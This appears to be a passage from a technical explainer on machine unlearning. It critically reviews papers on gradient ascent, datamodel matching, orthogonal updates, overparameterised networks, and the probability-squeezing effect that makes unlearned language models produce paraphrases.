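Developers often try to repair a model after ascent by fine-tuning it on retained data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use a small non-convex example to argue that this can fail. It has 14 examples at four positions on a line:

| Position | Label | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4, of which 2 are to be forgotten |

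The network has two weights, and its output depends on ax + bx². It can divide the line with a single cut near 0, calling everything to the right positive, which mislabels only the example at 3. Or it can call only a band around 1 positive, which mislabels the examples at 4. In descent-ascent, the two forget examples at 4 cancel the two retained ones, so that position stops counting:

| | Original data | Retained data | Descent-ascent |
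|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 13 right, 1 wrong | 11 right, 1 wrong | 9 right, 1 wrong |
| Band | 10 right, 4 wrong | 10 right, 2 wrong | 10 right, 0 wrong |

Retraining therefore keeps the cut, while descent-ascent switches to the band and mislabels both retained examples at 4. Fine-tuning on the retained data may not undo the switch. By then the network classifies the examples at 4 as negative with such high confidence that small changes in the weights barely affect its output there, so their gradient almost vanishes. Changing the balance between ascent and descent would fix this case, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar case exists for any balance.

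The counts weight every mistake equally, but the loss printed in the paper doesn't. That loss compares outputs between 0 and 1 with labels of −1 and 1, so mislabelling a negative example adds about 3 to the squared error, while mislabelling a positive one adds only about 1. With the paper's other numbers, the band has a lower loss than the cut on the retained data too (about 3.0 against 3.2). The printed example therefore doesn't show descent-ascent reaching a worse minimum than retraining, although non-convex models can get stuck after ascent.

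### Tests on image classifiers

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested ascent, descent-ascent and a popular related method called SCRUB on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They scored the results with KLoM (KL divergence of margins), a measure that Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues proposed in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct label. For each image, KLoM compares the distribution of margins across 100 unlearned models with the distribution across 100 retrained models. A score of zero means the distributions match. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues reported the 95th percentile of the scores for each set of images, because the average can be good even when the errors on some images are large.

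KLoM also catches failures that some other tests miss. A classifier that guesses at random treats forgotten and new images alike, so it passes a test that checks only for a difference between them. But its margins are very different from those of a retrained model, so it gets a poor KLoM score.

Three of the nine forget sets contained 10, 100 or 500 random images. The other six contained images that stood out in the two strongest patterns of influence between training images. The researchers tried 35 combinations of learning rate and duration for plain ascent and 48 combinations of settings for each other method, and reported all of them instead of only the best.

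Most runs of ascent and descent-ascent either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When the forget set was highly influential images from the strongest pattern, no run showed any sign of unlearning. When it was random images, some ascent runs came closer to the retrained models on the forget set but did significant damage elsewhere. When it was images from the second pattern, some descent-ascent runs improved the forget score without breaking the model. These runs used about 25% as much compute as retraining to forget 0.2% of the data. SCRUB mostly stayed close to the original model.

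With only 10 random images to forget, a few runs of plain ascent appeared to succeed, which Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". If a developer tries enough combinations of learning rate and duration, some run is likely to stop near the retrained model, just as ascent in the one-weight model passes w = 1 on its way down. These runs show that ascent can come close to retraining on an easy forget set, but a developer could identify them only by their KLoM scores. Computing those scores requires retrained models, which would make ascent unnecessary.

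These experiments are good evidence that ascent is unreliable, but weaker evidence that overlap is the cause. The influential sets differ from the random ones both in how much their images affect the model and in how they relate to the retained data. The researchers did not directly measure the dependence between the forgotten and retained data, and they list which correlations do the most harm as an open problem. In the main text, they also promise results for a larger network and dataset, but in the appendix they report tests of the unlearning methods only on CIFAR-10.

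On easy datasets, a method can seem to succeed while barely changing the model. The appendix gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, where the original and retrained models are almost indistinguishable even when the forget set is 10% of the data. The original model's KLoM score there is 1.79 on the forget set and 1.65 on the retain set.

### The missing target

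Georgiev and colleagues explain the same failures differently. They attribute them to the *missing-targets problem*, which they credit an earlier paper with identifying: a developer who uses ascent doesn't know what the loss on each forgotten example should be. The right loss varies between examples. It may be barely higher than before if the retained data contain similar examples. The loss on some retained examples should rise too, if the model had learned them partly from similar examples in the forget set. When the researchers followed individual images through a run of SCRUB, different images reached their targets at different times and then went past them, so no single stopping time could be right for all of them.

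This account is compatible with the one based on overlap. Overlap determines where the targets are, and ascent has no information about them.

To test whether targets would solve the problem, Georgiev and colleagues first assumed that the developer could see a retrained model's outputs. Their method, *oracle matching*, trains the original model on the forget set and a sample of retained examples to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and those of the retrained model. In the one-weight model, the retrained output is 1, so the method descends on (w − 1)² and settles at 1, whereas ascent on the 3 would have continued past 1.

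On image classifiers, oracle matching closely reproduced the retrained models' predictions, including on images it had not used. It took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while retraining took more than 60% to match its score on the forget set. It needed only a sample of retained images equal to about 4% of the dataset. This is important evidence that ordinary gradient steps can get from the original model to one that behaves like the retrained model. For these classifiers, such a model is close to the original, and gradient descent finds it quickly when it has the right targets.

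A real developer has no retrained model, so the targets have to come from a prediction. Georgiev and colleagues use *datamodels*, which estimate how a model's output on one input depends on which examples were in the training set. To build them, they train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula to the outputs. Each training example x_i gets a coefficient β_i for each input of interest. The predicted output of the retrained model is then

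original output − Σ β_i, summed over the forget set

For example, suppose the original model's margin on a photograph of a cat is 4.0. If the forget set contains that photograph, with a coefficient of 1.2, and a similar one, with a coefficient of 0.3, the target is 4.0 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.5. Training the model towards such targets is called *datamodel matching*. Its success bears on premise (1) because the network's predictions in these experiments were close to a sum of separate contributions from the training examples, even though its weights are not such a sum.

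Datamodel matching came close to full retraining on KLoM and did better than all the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison. Those methods often scored worse than the unchanged original model. Some errors remained on the least typical retained and test images.

The experiments also showed why overlap matters. A simpler version of the formula kept only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example. It worked as well as the full formula for random forget sets, whose members have little to do with one another. It did worse for sets of related images, where each image also affects the model's predictions for the others.

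Georgiev and colleagues retrained between 1,000 and 40,000 models to estimate the datamodels. They did not count this in the computation they reported, because one set of datamodels can serve many deletion requests. A faster estimator, TRAK, used about a thousandth of the computation and did better than the earlier methods, though less well than full datamodels. Even the least demanding estimators need at least about as much computation as training the original model. The tests covered image classification with few classes. A language model scores many thousands of tokens, and estimating the effect on each score would take much more computation.

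Georgiev and colleagues also give a case where overlap is small and ascent starts well. They fitted a linear model with 400 weights to 100 random examples and then removed 5 of the examples. Less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights lay in directions that the retained examples covered. Descent-ascent first moved quickly towards the retrained weights, then went past them and diverged. This failure was due entirely to the missing target, whereas in the one-weight logistic model even the first step was wrong.

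### When forgetting requires new learning

Overlap can also hide a pattern in the retained data. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) constructed a dataset with two clues to the correct label. A simple shortcut works for every example, while a more complex pattern works in the retained data but points to the wrong label in the forget set. The pattern is faint in the retained examples and strong in the forgotten ones, so their contributions cancel. For instance, if the forget set is 1% of the data, the retained examples contribute 0.99 × 0.01 (share of the data × strength of the pattern) and the forgotten ones contribute 0.01 × 0.99 in the opposite direction.

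A model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the pattern becomes useful, and a model retrained on the remaining data relies on it instead. To match the retrained model, the original model must therefore learn the pattern, even if the forget set is tiny.

Dolgova and colleagues prove that plain ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the pattern. If the initial weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough, however, this takes almost as long as retraining, so ascent loses the speed advantage that made it attractive. In the same setting, training on random labels for the forget set never reaches the right balance.

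They also tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier after removing 20% of its training data. To see which features each model had kept, they froze it, trained a new final layer and measured its accuracy on photographs of flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3% and the original 89.7%. A form of descent-ascent scored 84.4%, and fine-tuning on the retained data alone scored 79.6%.

These results show a limit of matching only predictions, as datamodel matching does. Dolgova and colleagues prove that two models with identical predictions but different internal features can make different predictions after a single training step on their final layers.

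### Keeping the two gradients apart

Another response to overlap is to change the update so that forgetting interferes less with the retained data. Let g_F and g_R be the gradients of the forget loss and the retained loss. *Gradient surgery* removes from g_F the part that lies along g_R before the ascent step:

g_F − ((g_R · g_F) / (g_R · g_R)) g_R

If g_R is (1, 0) and g_F is (0.8, 0.6), the step follows (0, 0.6). To first order, it leaves the retained loss unchanged.

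A step along the projected gradient still has a second-order effect on the retained loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) approximates this change as ½η² g⊥ᵀH_R g⊥, where H_R is the Hessian of the retained loss and g⊥ is the projected gradient. In the example, a curvature of 100 in the second direction and a learning rate η of 0.1 would raise the retained loss by 0.18 in one step. If unlearning starts at an exact minimum of the training loss, with no ridge penalty, the gradients of the two sets cancel, so they point in opposite directions and the projected gradient is zero.

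Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, change the loss instead. Their method, unlearning via orthogonalization, minimises

retained loss + β cos²ϑ

where ϑ is the angle between the two gradients and β sets the strength of the second term. That term is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. The aim is for training on the retained data to proceed without relearning the forget set. Nothing in the formula directly raises the loss on the forget set. Each step uses second derivatives, but only through products of a Hessian and a vector.

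Mandal and Gottwald tested UNO on image generators. In one experiment, they tried to make a generator of handwritten digits stop producing the digit 1. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Their comparison includes a variant of gradient surgery that removes the part of g_R along g_F and then descends on the retained data.

| Method | Time until at most 2% of images were 1s (seconds) | FID |
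|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 20.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.024 | 612.3 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.025 | 266.9 |
| Gradient surgery | 1.016 | 23.0 |
| UNO | 0.055 | 21.8 |

Plain gradient ascent was fastest but ruined the generator. UNO was about 18 times as fast as gradient surgery and preserved image quality. When the task was to stop generating male faces, plain ascent produced only white images. UNO succeeded in about half a second, while gradient surgery did not reach the 2% threshold in the time allowed.

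These scores show only that the generators stopped producing the unwanted images. In a relearning test, Mandal and Gottwald trained each model for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class and compared it with a model retrained without that class. On digits, the increase in the UNO model's production of the forgotten class was 27% as large as the retrained model's. On faces, it was 136% as large, which suggests that the UNO model still held information about male faces. Each figure comes from a single run. The digit result does not match retraining either, because the UNO model relearned the digit less than a model that had never seen it.

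Orthogonal updates reduce damage but do not supply a target for the forget set. Work on language models uses the same idea. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) groups UNO with several methods that keep unlearning updates away from directions important to the retained data. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) handles repeated deletion requests by projecting each update away from directions associated with earlier forget sets, so that each new request undoes less of the earlier unlearning.

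UNO and datamodel matching both need retained data, so they give up the compute savings that gradient ascent gets from using only the forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues add the privacy concern that accounting for overlap may require a developer to re-examine sensitive records that nobody asked to delete.

### How the 2026 survey describes the paper

This chain of premises comes from a survey by Shankar and colleagues, which credits *Ascent Fails to Forget* with a proof that ascent "systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterized networks". The paper proves less than that. Its theorems concern random forget sets and simplified logistic regression, and its non-convex example is a network with two weights. In the appendix, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call an extension to networks with several layers valuable but technically challenging, and acknowledge that their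 proofs don't rule out that ascent could succeed in more complex models.

Shankar and colleagues also credit the paper with finding that ascent leaves "latent representations largely intact", but none of the paper's experiments examined internal representations. KLoM measures only outputs, and the networks were image classifiers, not language models. In the one-weight logistic model, by contrast, descent-ascent takes the weight to zero and destroys everything the model had learned.

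Finally, they cite the paper for the claim that training is non-convex and path-dependent. But its main theoretical example is convex, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say that their conclusions about minima do not depend on the training dynamics. The paper better supports the survey's claim that aggressive ascent can damage a model, since its experiments on CIFAR-10 show such damage.

The paper therefore supports step (4) of the argument, that ascent does not reach the retrained model, but only for certain kinds of overlap and for the image classifiers the researchers tested. It provides no evidence for step (5), that the knowledge remains in the weights.

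## When a network has more parameters than its data can fix

The one-weight model trained on the numbers 1 and 3 can't fit both, so both examples keep a non-zero gradient after training. An overparameterised network can fit every example, and the effect of gradient ascent then depends on the loss. With squared error, a perfect fit has a gradient of exactly zero, and *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that an ascent step does nothing. With logistic loss, the gradient shrinks during training but never disappears, and *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that one step of the right size is enough for unlearning.

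### When the loss no longer picks out one model

Suppose a linear model with three weights has to output 1 for each of the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Training gives the weights (1, 1, 1/3), which fit all three exactly. The developer now has to make the model forget the third input. Any weights of the form (1, 1, c) fit the other two inputs exactly, so if forgetting only means reaching the lowest loss on the retain set, the original model has already forgotten. Yet its third weight still shows the influence of the third input, because neither retained input has a nonzero third entry.

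Block and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. Their target is the simplest model that minimises the loss on the retained data, where a function R measures complexity. If R is the length of the weight vector, the target in this example is (1, 1, 0). Gradient descent on the retained data, starting from zero, would reach the same weights because every update is a combination of the two retained inputs. So in linear regression the target is the retrained model. Ordinary training of a deep network may not find the simplest fit, so for deep networks the definition replaces the retrained model with an idealised one.

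Experiments on real networks also suggest that a low loss is weak evidence that unlearning has worked. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) looked for paths through weight space along which the loss stays low. Such paths connected many unlearned models, but models in the same low-loss region could differ substantially on privacy measures. Tests along straight lines suggested that most approximate unlearning methods produce models that work differently from retrained ones.

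The negative theorem of Block and colleagues covers any update that combines the loss gradients on the forget and retain sets, measured at the original weights, with optional random noise. Plain ascent, descent-ascent and the influence-function step all have this form. For a linear model with squared error, an example's gradient is proportional to the model's error on it. If the model fits the data perfectly, every gradient is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a learning rate or an inverse Hessian, so the update changes the model only by any noise it adds.

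### Shrinking what the retained data do not support

Block and colleagues replace the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the model's output, which does not vanish when the fit is perfect. In a linear model, the output gradient for an example is simply its input. If a change Δ in the weights is at right angles to the output gradients of all the retained examples, it leaves the predictions on them unchanged to first order. The method looks for the change of this kind that gives the simplest model:

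minimise R(θ* + Δ) + R̂(Δ), subject to ∇f(θ*, xᵢ) · Δ = 0 for every retained xᵢ

Here θ* is the original weights, f is the model's output, and R̂ is a penalty that keeps Δ within the range where the first-order approximation holds. In the three-weight example, Δ can change only the third weight, and the shortest resulting weight vector is (1, 1, 0), which is the retrained model.

The proofs guarantee the exact target for linear models, and for networks of several linear layers with a suitable R̂. For a network with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation, R counts the active neurons. There, the proofs guarantee only that the resulting network fits the retained data with no more active neurons than there are retained examples. The method switches off the surplus neurons and erases their incoming weights. Block and colleagues conclude that the network then shows no trace of the forget set,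 even in its internal representations. This conclusion goes further than their proof, because the surviving neurons keep incoming weights that training on the forget set helped to shape.

The practical version, MinNorm-OG, repeats four steps:

1. It computes the output gradients for a sample of retained examples.
2. It splits the weight vector into a part that lies in the span of those gradients and a remainder at right angles to them.
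3. It shrinks the remainder by a chosen fraction.
4. It takes an ordinary descent step on the retained data.

None of these steps uses the forget set, so this is the opposite of local unlearning. The method erases whatever the sampled examples do not support, so the choice of sample matters. If the sample in the three-weight example held only (1, 0, 0), removing the whole remainder would leave the weights at (1, 0, 0), and the model would output 0 for the other retained input. Removing only part of the remainder and continuing to train on retained data reduce this risk. For a language model, however, any sample small enough to be practical would cover only a tiny part of what the model should keep.

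### What happened to ascent in the experiments

In one experiment, Block and colleagues trained a small network on 50 points from a sine curve and 5 stray points at a height of 1.5, which it then had to forget. They scored each method by the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve between −15 and 15. The medians over 20 trials were:

| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
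|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Descent on the retained data | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Descent-ascent | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG did best, but its scores are less impressive than its ranking. A network that output zero everywhere would score 1. The sine curve is also an ideal that a network retrained on 50 points would probably miss somewhere too.

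Ascent moved far from the curve, although the theorem might suggest it would stay still. A real network fits its data only approximately, so small gradients remain. All the methods also used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of ordinary size.

In another experiment, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In the retained images each digit had its own colour, while in the forget set the colours were swapped. A model trained only on the retained images would rely on colour, which is easier to learn than shape, so the score was each unlearned model's accuracy at sorting images by colour. With access to 1% of the retained data, MinNorm-OG reached 100% after five passes. Descent-ascent reached 90% after five passes and 100% after eight, although the theorem implies that it is ineffective. Plain ascent stayed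 at 50%, no better than guessing.

### Why long training leaves a weighted sum

Melamed and colleagues study classifiers that choose between the labels +1 and −1. An example's margin is its label y times the model's output N, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A model that already classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss by making its weights larger, so the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

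Earlier theorems, on which this work builds, identify the limiting direction. It satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ N(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

This is *margin maximisation*. The shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 have the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Training tends toward that direction because an example's gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as its margin grows, so late in training the examples with the smallest margins account for almost all of the gradient.

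The first-order conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, require the weights to have the form

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(θ, xᵢ)

The coefficients λᵢ are never negative, and they can be positive only for examples with a margin of 1. In a linear model ∇N is the input, so the weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training builds this sum by adding a multiple of every input at each step, with the sign of its label. The margin-maximisation result gives the final total for each input.

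The finished weights are therefore a sum with one term for each example, apart from their overall scale, which is just what premise (1) of the argument against ascent denies. An ascent step on example l moves the weights along −y_l ∇N(θ, x_l), the direction that shrinks that example's term. If ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the example's margin, a learning rate of

β = λ_l / |ℓ′(margin)|

cancels the term exactly and leaves the others alone.

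### When the forgotten example overlaps with a retained one

The same three inputs, now all with the label +1, show when cancelling a term is enough. The maximum-margin weights are again (1, 1, 1/3), and they split into

(5/9)(1, 0, 0) + 1(0, 1, 0) + (5/9)(0.8, 0, 0.6)

Cancelling the last term leaves (0.56, 1, 0), whereas retraining gives (1, 1, 0). The margin of the retained example (1, 0, 0) has dropped by 44%, from 1 to 0.56.

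The loss arises because the forgotten example had supplied part of its neighbour's margin. With both in the training set, (1, 0, 0) needed a coefficient of only 5/9 to reach a margin of 1. Without the forgotten example, it needs a coefficient of 1. So premise (1) is wrong about the form of the weights here, since the terms are separate, but right about what matters for unlearning, since the size of each term depends on the other examples.

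Ascent slightly increases the angle between the model's weights and the retrained weights, from 13 degrees to 16. A step a little under half as long would reduce the angle to 10 degrees. No step can reduce it to zero, because the correct change affects only the third weight and ascent always changes the first as well. Ascent also lowers the forgotten example's margin too far, to 0.44, whereas the retrained model would still give it 0.8.

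If the forgotten input is instead (0, 0, 1), at right angles to the other two, the weights before unlearning are (1, 1, 1) and every coefficient is 1. Cancelling the forgotten input's term gives (1, 1, 0), which removes that input's contribution completely and leaves the fit to the retained examples unchanged. The theorem extends this result, with a small error, to nearly orthogonal data. The theorem is consistent with the failures that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found, because those came from overlap between the forget and retain sets.

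### How large the step has to be

As training continues and the weights grow, the term to cancel grows in proportion, while the loss gradient shrinks much faster. For the forgotten example (0.8, 0, 0.6), the required learning rates are:

| Margin reached in training | Probability of the right label | Size of the loss gradient | Distance to move | Learning rate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
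| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 2.8 | 415 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5.6 | 122,000 |

The values in the gradient column are approaching the exact zero described by Block and colleagues. Any nonzero gradient still points along the term to cancel, and a large enough learning rate makes up for its small size. When the gradient is exactly zero, the update is also zero at any learning rate.

In a linear model, many small steps can replace one huge step because they all go in the same direction. At a margin of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, cancelling the term takes about 219,000 steps. The gradient grows during the run, so only about 900 more steps would bring the forgotten example's margin to zero. A developer would have little time to notice that the term had been cancelled, after seeing the model barely change for most of the run.

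Choosing the step also requires the coefficient λ. For a linear model with nearly orthogonal data, Melamed and colleagues prove that λ is close to 1 divided by the squared length of the input, so a developer could estimate it without the retained data. In the overlapping example, that estimate would be 1 when the true value is 5/9, so the step would overshoot even further. In general, finding λ requires working out how the whole training set accounts for the weights, and each example in the forget set needs a suitable coefficient.

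### What the theorem requires and what it measures

The proof requires a trained model that already nearly satisfies the KKT conditions, and inputs that are nearly equal in length and very nearly at right angles to each other. For a linear model trained on m examples, the inner product of any two inputs must be below 0.1/(4m). With three examples the limit is about 0.008, far below the overlapping pair's inner product of 0.8 above.

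The paper's second part covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Removing one example's term can switch a neuron on or off for a retained example, which changes the gradients that make up the sum. The proof therefore constructs a second set of weights, very close to the result of ascent, by adding a little of the retained inputs to each neuron's weights so that every neuron stays on or off as before. These corrected weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions for the retained data. Ascent doesn't make this correction, but its result points in almost the same direction.

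The limit on overlap is much stricter for these networks because it also shrinks with the number of neurons. Melamed and colleagues tested networks with 400 neurons on 10 random examples in 1,000 dimensions. The theorem's formula limits the inner products to about 0.0000006, but random inputs in 1,000 dimensions typically have inner products of around 0.03, some 50,000 times as large. In the test, steps much longer or shorter than the prescribed one left the model further from satisfying the conditions for the retained data. This suggests that the prescribed size is useful even when inputs overlap far more than the proof allows, though the test problem was very small.

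In this theory, unlearning succeeds if the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as some weights that nearly satisfy the KKT conditions for the retained data. Melamed and colleagues describe this as necessary for unlearning, since a retrained model would also satisfy the conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the unlearned model matches the retrained one. For a linear model, the margin problem has only one solution, so they can also bound the angle between the unlearned and retrained weights. A ReLU network may have many weight settings that satisfy the conditions, and retraining may lead to a different one than gradient ascent does.

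Similarity of direction alone is a weak test when there are many examples. With 1,000 orthogonal inputs of equal length, the original and retrained weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction) before any unlearning. The conditions on the sum are a stronger test, because the original weights still contain a whole term for the forgotten example.

The theory also covers a case where ascent does not harm accuracy on new data. The inputs come from two clusters, one for each label, and are nearly orthogonal, with slightly positive inner products within a cluster and slightly negative ones between clusters. Each training example therefore helps slightly to classify the others in its cluster. After ascent removes one example, the network can still use the rest to classify new points correctly with high probability.

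### Varying the width of a network

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found that wide networks were mostly easier to unlearn than narrow ones, which suggests that extra parameters don't make loss gradients useless in practice. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at 21 widths each, from 2% to 100% of the standard width, and a simpler network at 13 widths. They counted a network as overparameterised if it misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images, and underparameterised if it misclassified more than 10%.

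They applied five unlearning methods, including descent-ascent but not plain ascent, and tuned each separately for every width, which took 64,656 unlearning runs. When the goal was privacy, the loss on the forgotten images should look like the loss on new images, so that a membership inference attack does no better than guessing. When the goal was removing bias, the network should stop giving the forgotten images their old labels. In both cases, accuracy on new images should stay high.

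The overparameterised networks usually achieved the best combination. Some narrow networks also scored well on privacy, but mainly because they had never memorised the images, so there was little to unlearn. Wide networks did well at removing bias only with methods that used the forget set. Training on the retained data with a penalty on large weights failed, probably because a network that has memorised an image will keep labelling it the same way unless the method uses that image.

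To see how the wide networks did this, Alon and Dar mapped the predicted labels on 300 flat slices through the space of images, each passing through one forgotten image and two retained ones. In overparameterised networks, unlearning tended to change the labels only near the forgotten image. Narrow networks are less able to make such local changes, because a change in one place forces changes elsewhere.

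This is good evidence that width reduces the damage from unlearning, but weaker evidence that it helps a network match the retrained model. The second goal rewards a network for getting every forgotten image wrong, whereas a retrained network would get some of them right. None of the tests measured whether knowledge remained in the weights, and a local change of label could easily be suppression rather than removal.

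### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models have enormous numbers of parameters, but pretraining doesn't put them in the situation that either theorem describes. It usually passes over most of the text only once or a few times, and the preceding words rarely determine the next one, so the loss stays well above zero. The gradient on an ordinary passage therefore doesn't vanish, and ascent can still change the parameters. The margin-maximisation result doesn't apply because it requires the average loss to fall below 1/m at some point in training, which for a million examples means below one millionth. The loss can get much closer to zero on passages that occur many times in the training text, since a model can learn them almost by heart.

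Fine-tuning is closer to both settings. Developers often make many passes over a few thousand examples, until the model reproduces the answers with near certainty and their gradients become small. But the weights still start from pretraining, so they are not a weighted sum over the fine-tuning examples alone. The examples are also far from orthogonal, because answers in the same language share vocabulary and grammar, so an update on one affects the others. The facts that Wu and colleagues mixed within passages are an extreme case. Most experiments on ascent in language models use fine-tuned facts, whose gradients are unusually small, so the results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

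Nobody seems to have repeated the width experiment on language models, but several papers compare models of different sizes. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and then applied unlearning. They used SimNPO and a method of their own that stops once the words to be forgotten no longer dominate their most likely alternatives. Larger models memorised more during fine-tuning, especially word for word. After unlearning, models of all sizes had forgotten about equally well, and the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. This agrees with the results on image classifiers.

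Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applied a reinforcement learning method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that unlearning was harder in the larger ones. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), a 13-billion-parameter image-and-text model still gave 36% of the answers it was meant to forget after NPO, compared with 22% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

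*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found no consistent benefit from size in models of this kind. In one family, the 8-billion-parameter model forgot more than the 4-billion-parameter model, but its score on retained facts fell to 64%, compared with 94% for the smaller model. Plain ascent barely affected one 7-billion-parameter model, which still scored 97.6% on the facts it was meant to forget. Either vanishing gradients or too low a learning rate could explain that result.

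The disagreement may arise partly because larger models have more to forget. If a larger model learns the fine-tuning data more thoroughly, comparing models after unlearning doesn't separate how much each one learned from how easily that knowledge can be removed. The range of sizes tested is also narrow. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

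## What repeated ascent does to a language model's predictions

A language model's loss extends the logistic loss from two labels to a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Gradient ascent on this loss starts slowly on memorised text, speeds up as the text becomes unlikely, and has no stopping point. This instability comes from the loss itself, so it would occur even if a developer could run training backwards exactly.

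### The push on a single token

For each possible next token, the model computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

Let y be the next token in a forget-set text, and let p_i be the probability the model assigns to token i. The loss on y is −log p_y. An ascent step of size η on the logits lowers the logit of y by η(1 − p_y) and raises the logit of every other token i by ηp_i.

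The push on the target token, 1 − p_y, is only 0.001 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.999, but 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. With just two tokens and a learning rate of 1, lowering the target's probability from 0.999 to 0.5 takes about 500 steps, and lowering it from 0.5 to below 0.001 takes five more. A developer who raises the learning rate because nothing seems to be happening will therefore be taking large steps when the push is near its maximum.

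With three tokens, logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first token as the target, ascent at the same learning rate gives:

| Steps | Target | Runner-up | Third token | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.145 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.428 | 0.544 | 0.028 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.937 | 0.014 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.0008 | 8.8 |

The first step takes 0.030 of probability from the target, and 94% of that goes to the runner-up. The third token gains a little at first and then loses almost everything. For small steps, a token i other than the target gains probability only if

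p_i > Σ p_j² − p_y

At the start, the right-hand side is negative, so both alternatives gain. After seven steps, it is 0.83, and only the runner-up is still above it.

### Why paraphrases can gain

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on work by Ren and Sutherland, calls this concentration of probability the *squeezing effect*. It analyses a model in which only the last layer changes. In that model, a step of ascent always lowers the target's probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. The less likely the target already is, the more strongly probability concentrates on that alternative.

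In real text, the most likely alternative to a word is often another way of saying the same thing. Suppose the forget set states that an author "typically writes in English". Ascent makes "typically" unlikely, so the model may produce "mainly" instead. The forget set doesn't contain the sentence beginning with "mainly writes in", so ascent has never directly lowered the probability of "English" after those words.

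*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports answers of this kind from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget 10% of TOFU, the dataset about fictitious authors. After NPO, the model answered a question about one author's language with "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, so by both measures the model appeared to have forgotten it.

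To see whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A second language model judged the most probable fifth to be closest in meaning to the answers in the forget set. Both ascent and NPO at first made this group more probable. Under ascent the group later became improbable too, as the model broke down, but under NPO it stayed probable. After NPO, the model's answers were almost as close in meaning to the originals as this group was, and much closer than a retrained model's answers.

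This is good evidence that squeezing occurs in language models. Shankar and colleagues go further and claim that complete suppression necessarily moves probability to nearby outputs, some of which mean the same as the target. The softmax guarantees only that the probability moves to other outputs. For example, if "French" is the second most likely output after "English", ascent on "English" favours a wrong answer.

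Ascent also changes weights that related text depends on, which can make paraphrases less likely. *UIPE* (2025) fine-tuned a model on a set of facts and on related knowledge, then applied ascent to the facts alone. Recall of the related knowledge also fell, but stopped falling towards the end. The paper measured recall by word overlap, which also drops when a model produces garbled text, so the experiment may overstate how far forgetting spread. Yu and colleagues found that the order of training can also determine whether a second wording disappears along with the first.

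Li and colleagues counter squeezing by also applying the unlearning loss to the model's own likely answers. In one version, they divide the target between the token in the forget set and the model's most likely tokens. In the three-token example, sharing half of the target between the two most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, reduces the upward push on the runner-up from 0.117 to 0.058. The push is still upward, but in their experiments the likely alternatives became steadily less probable instead of first becoming more probable.

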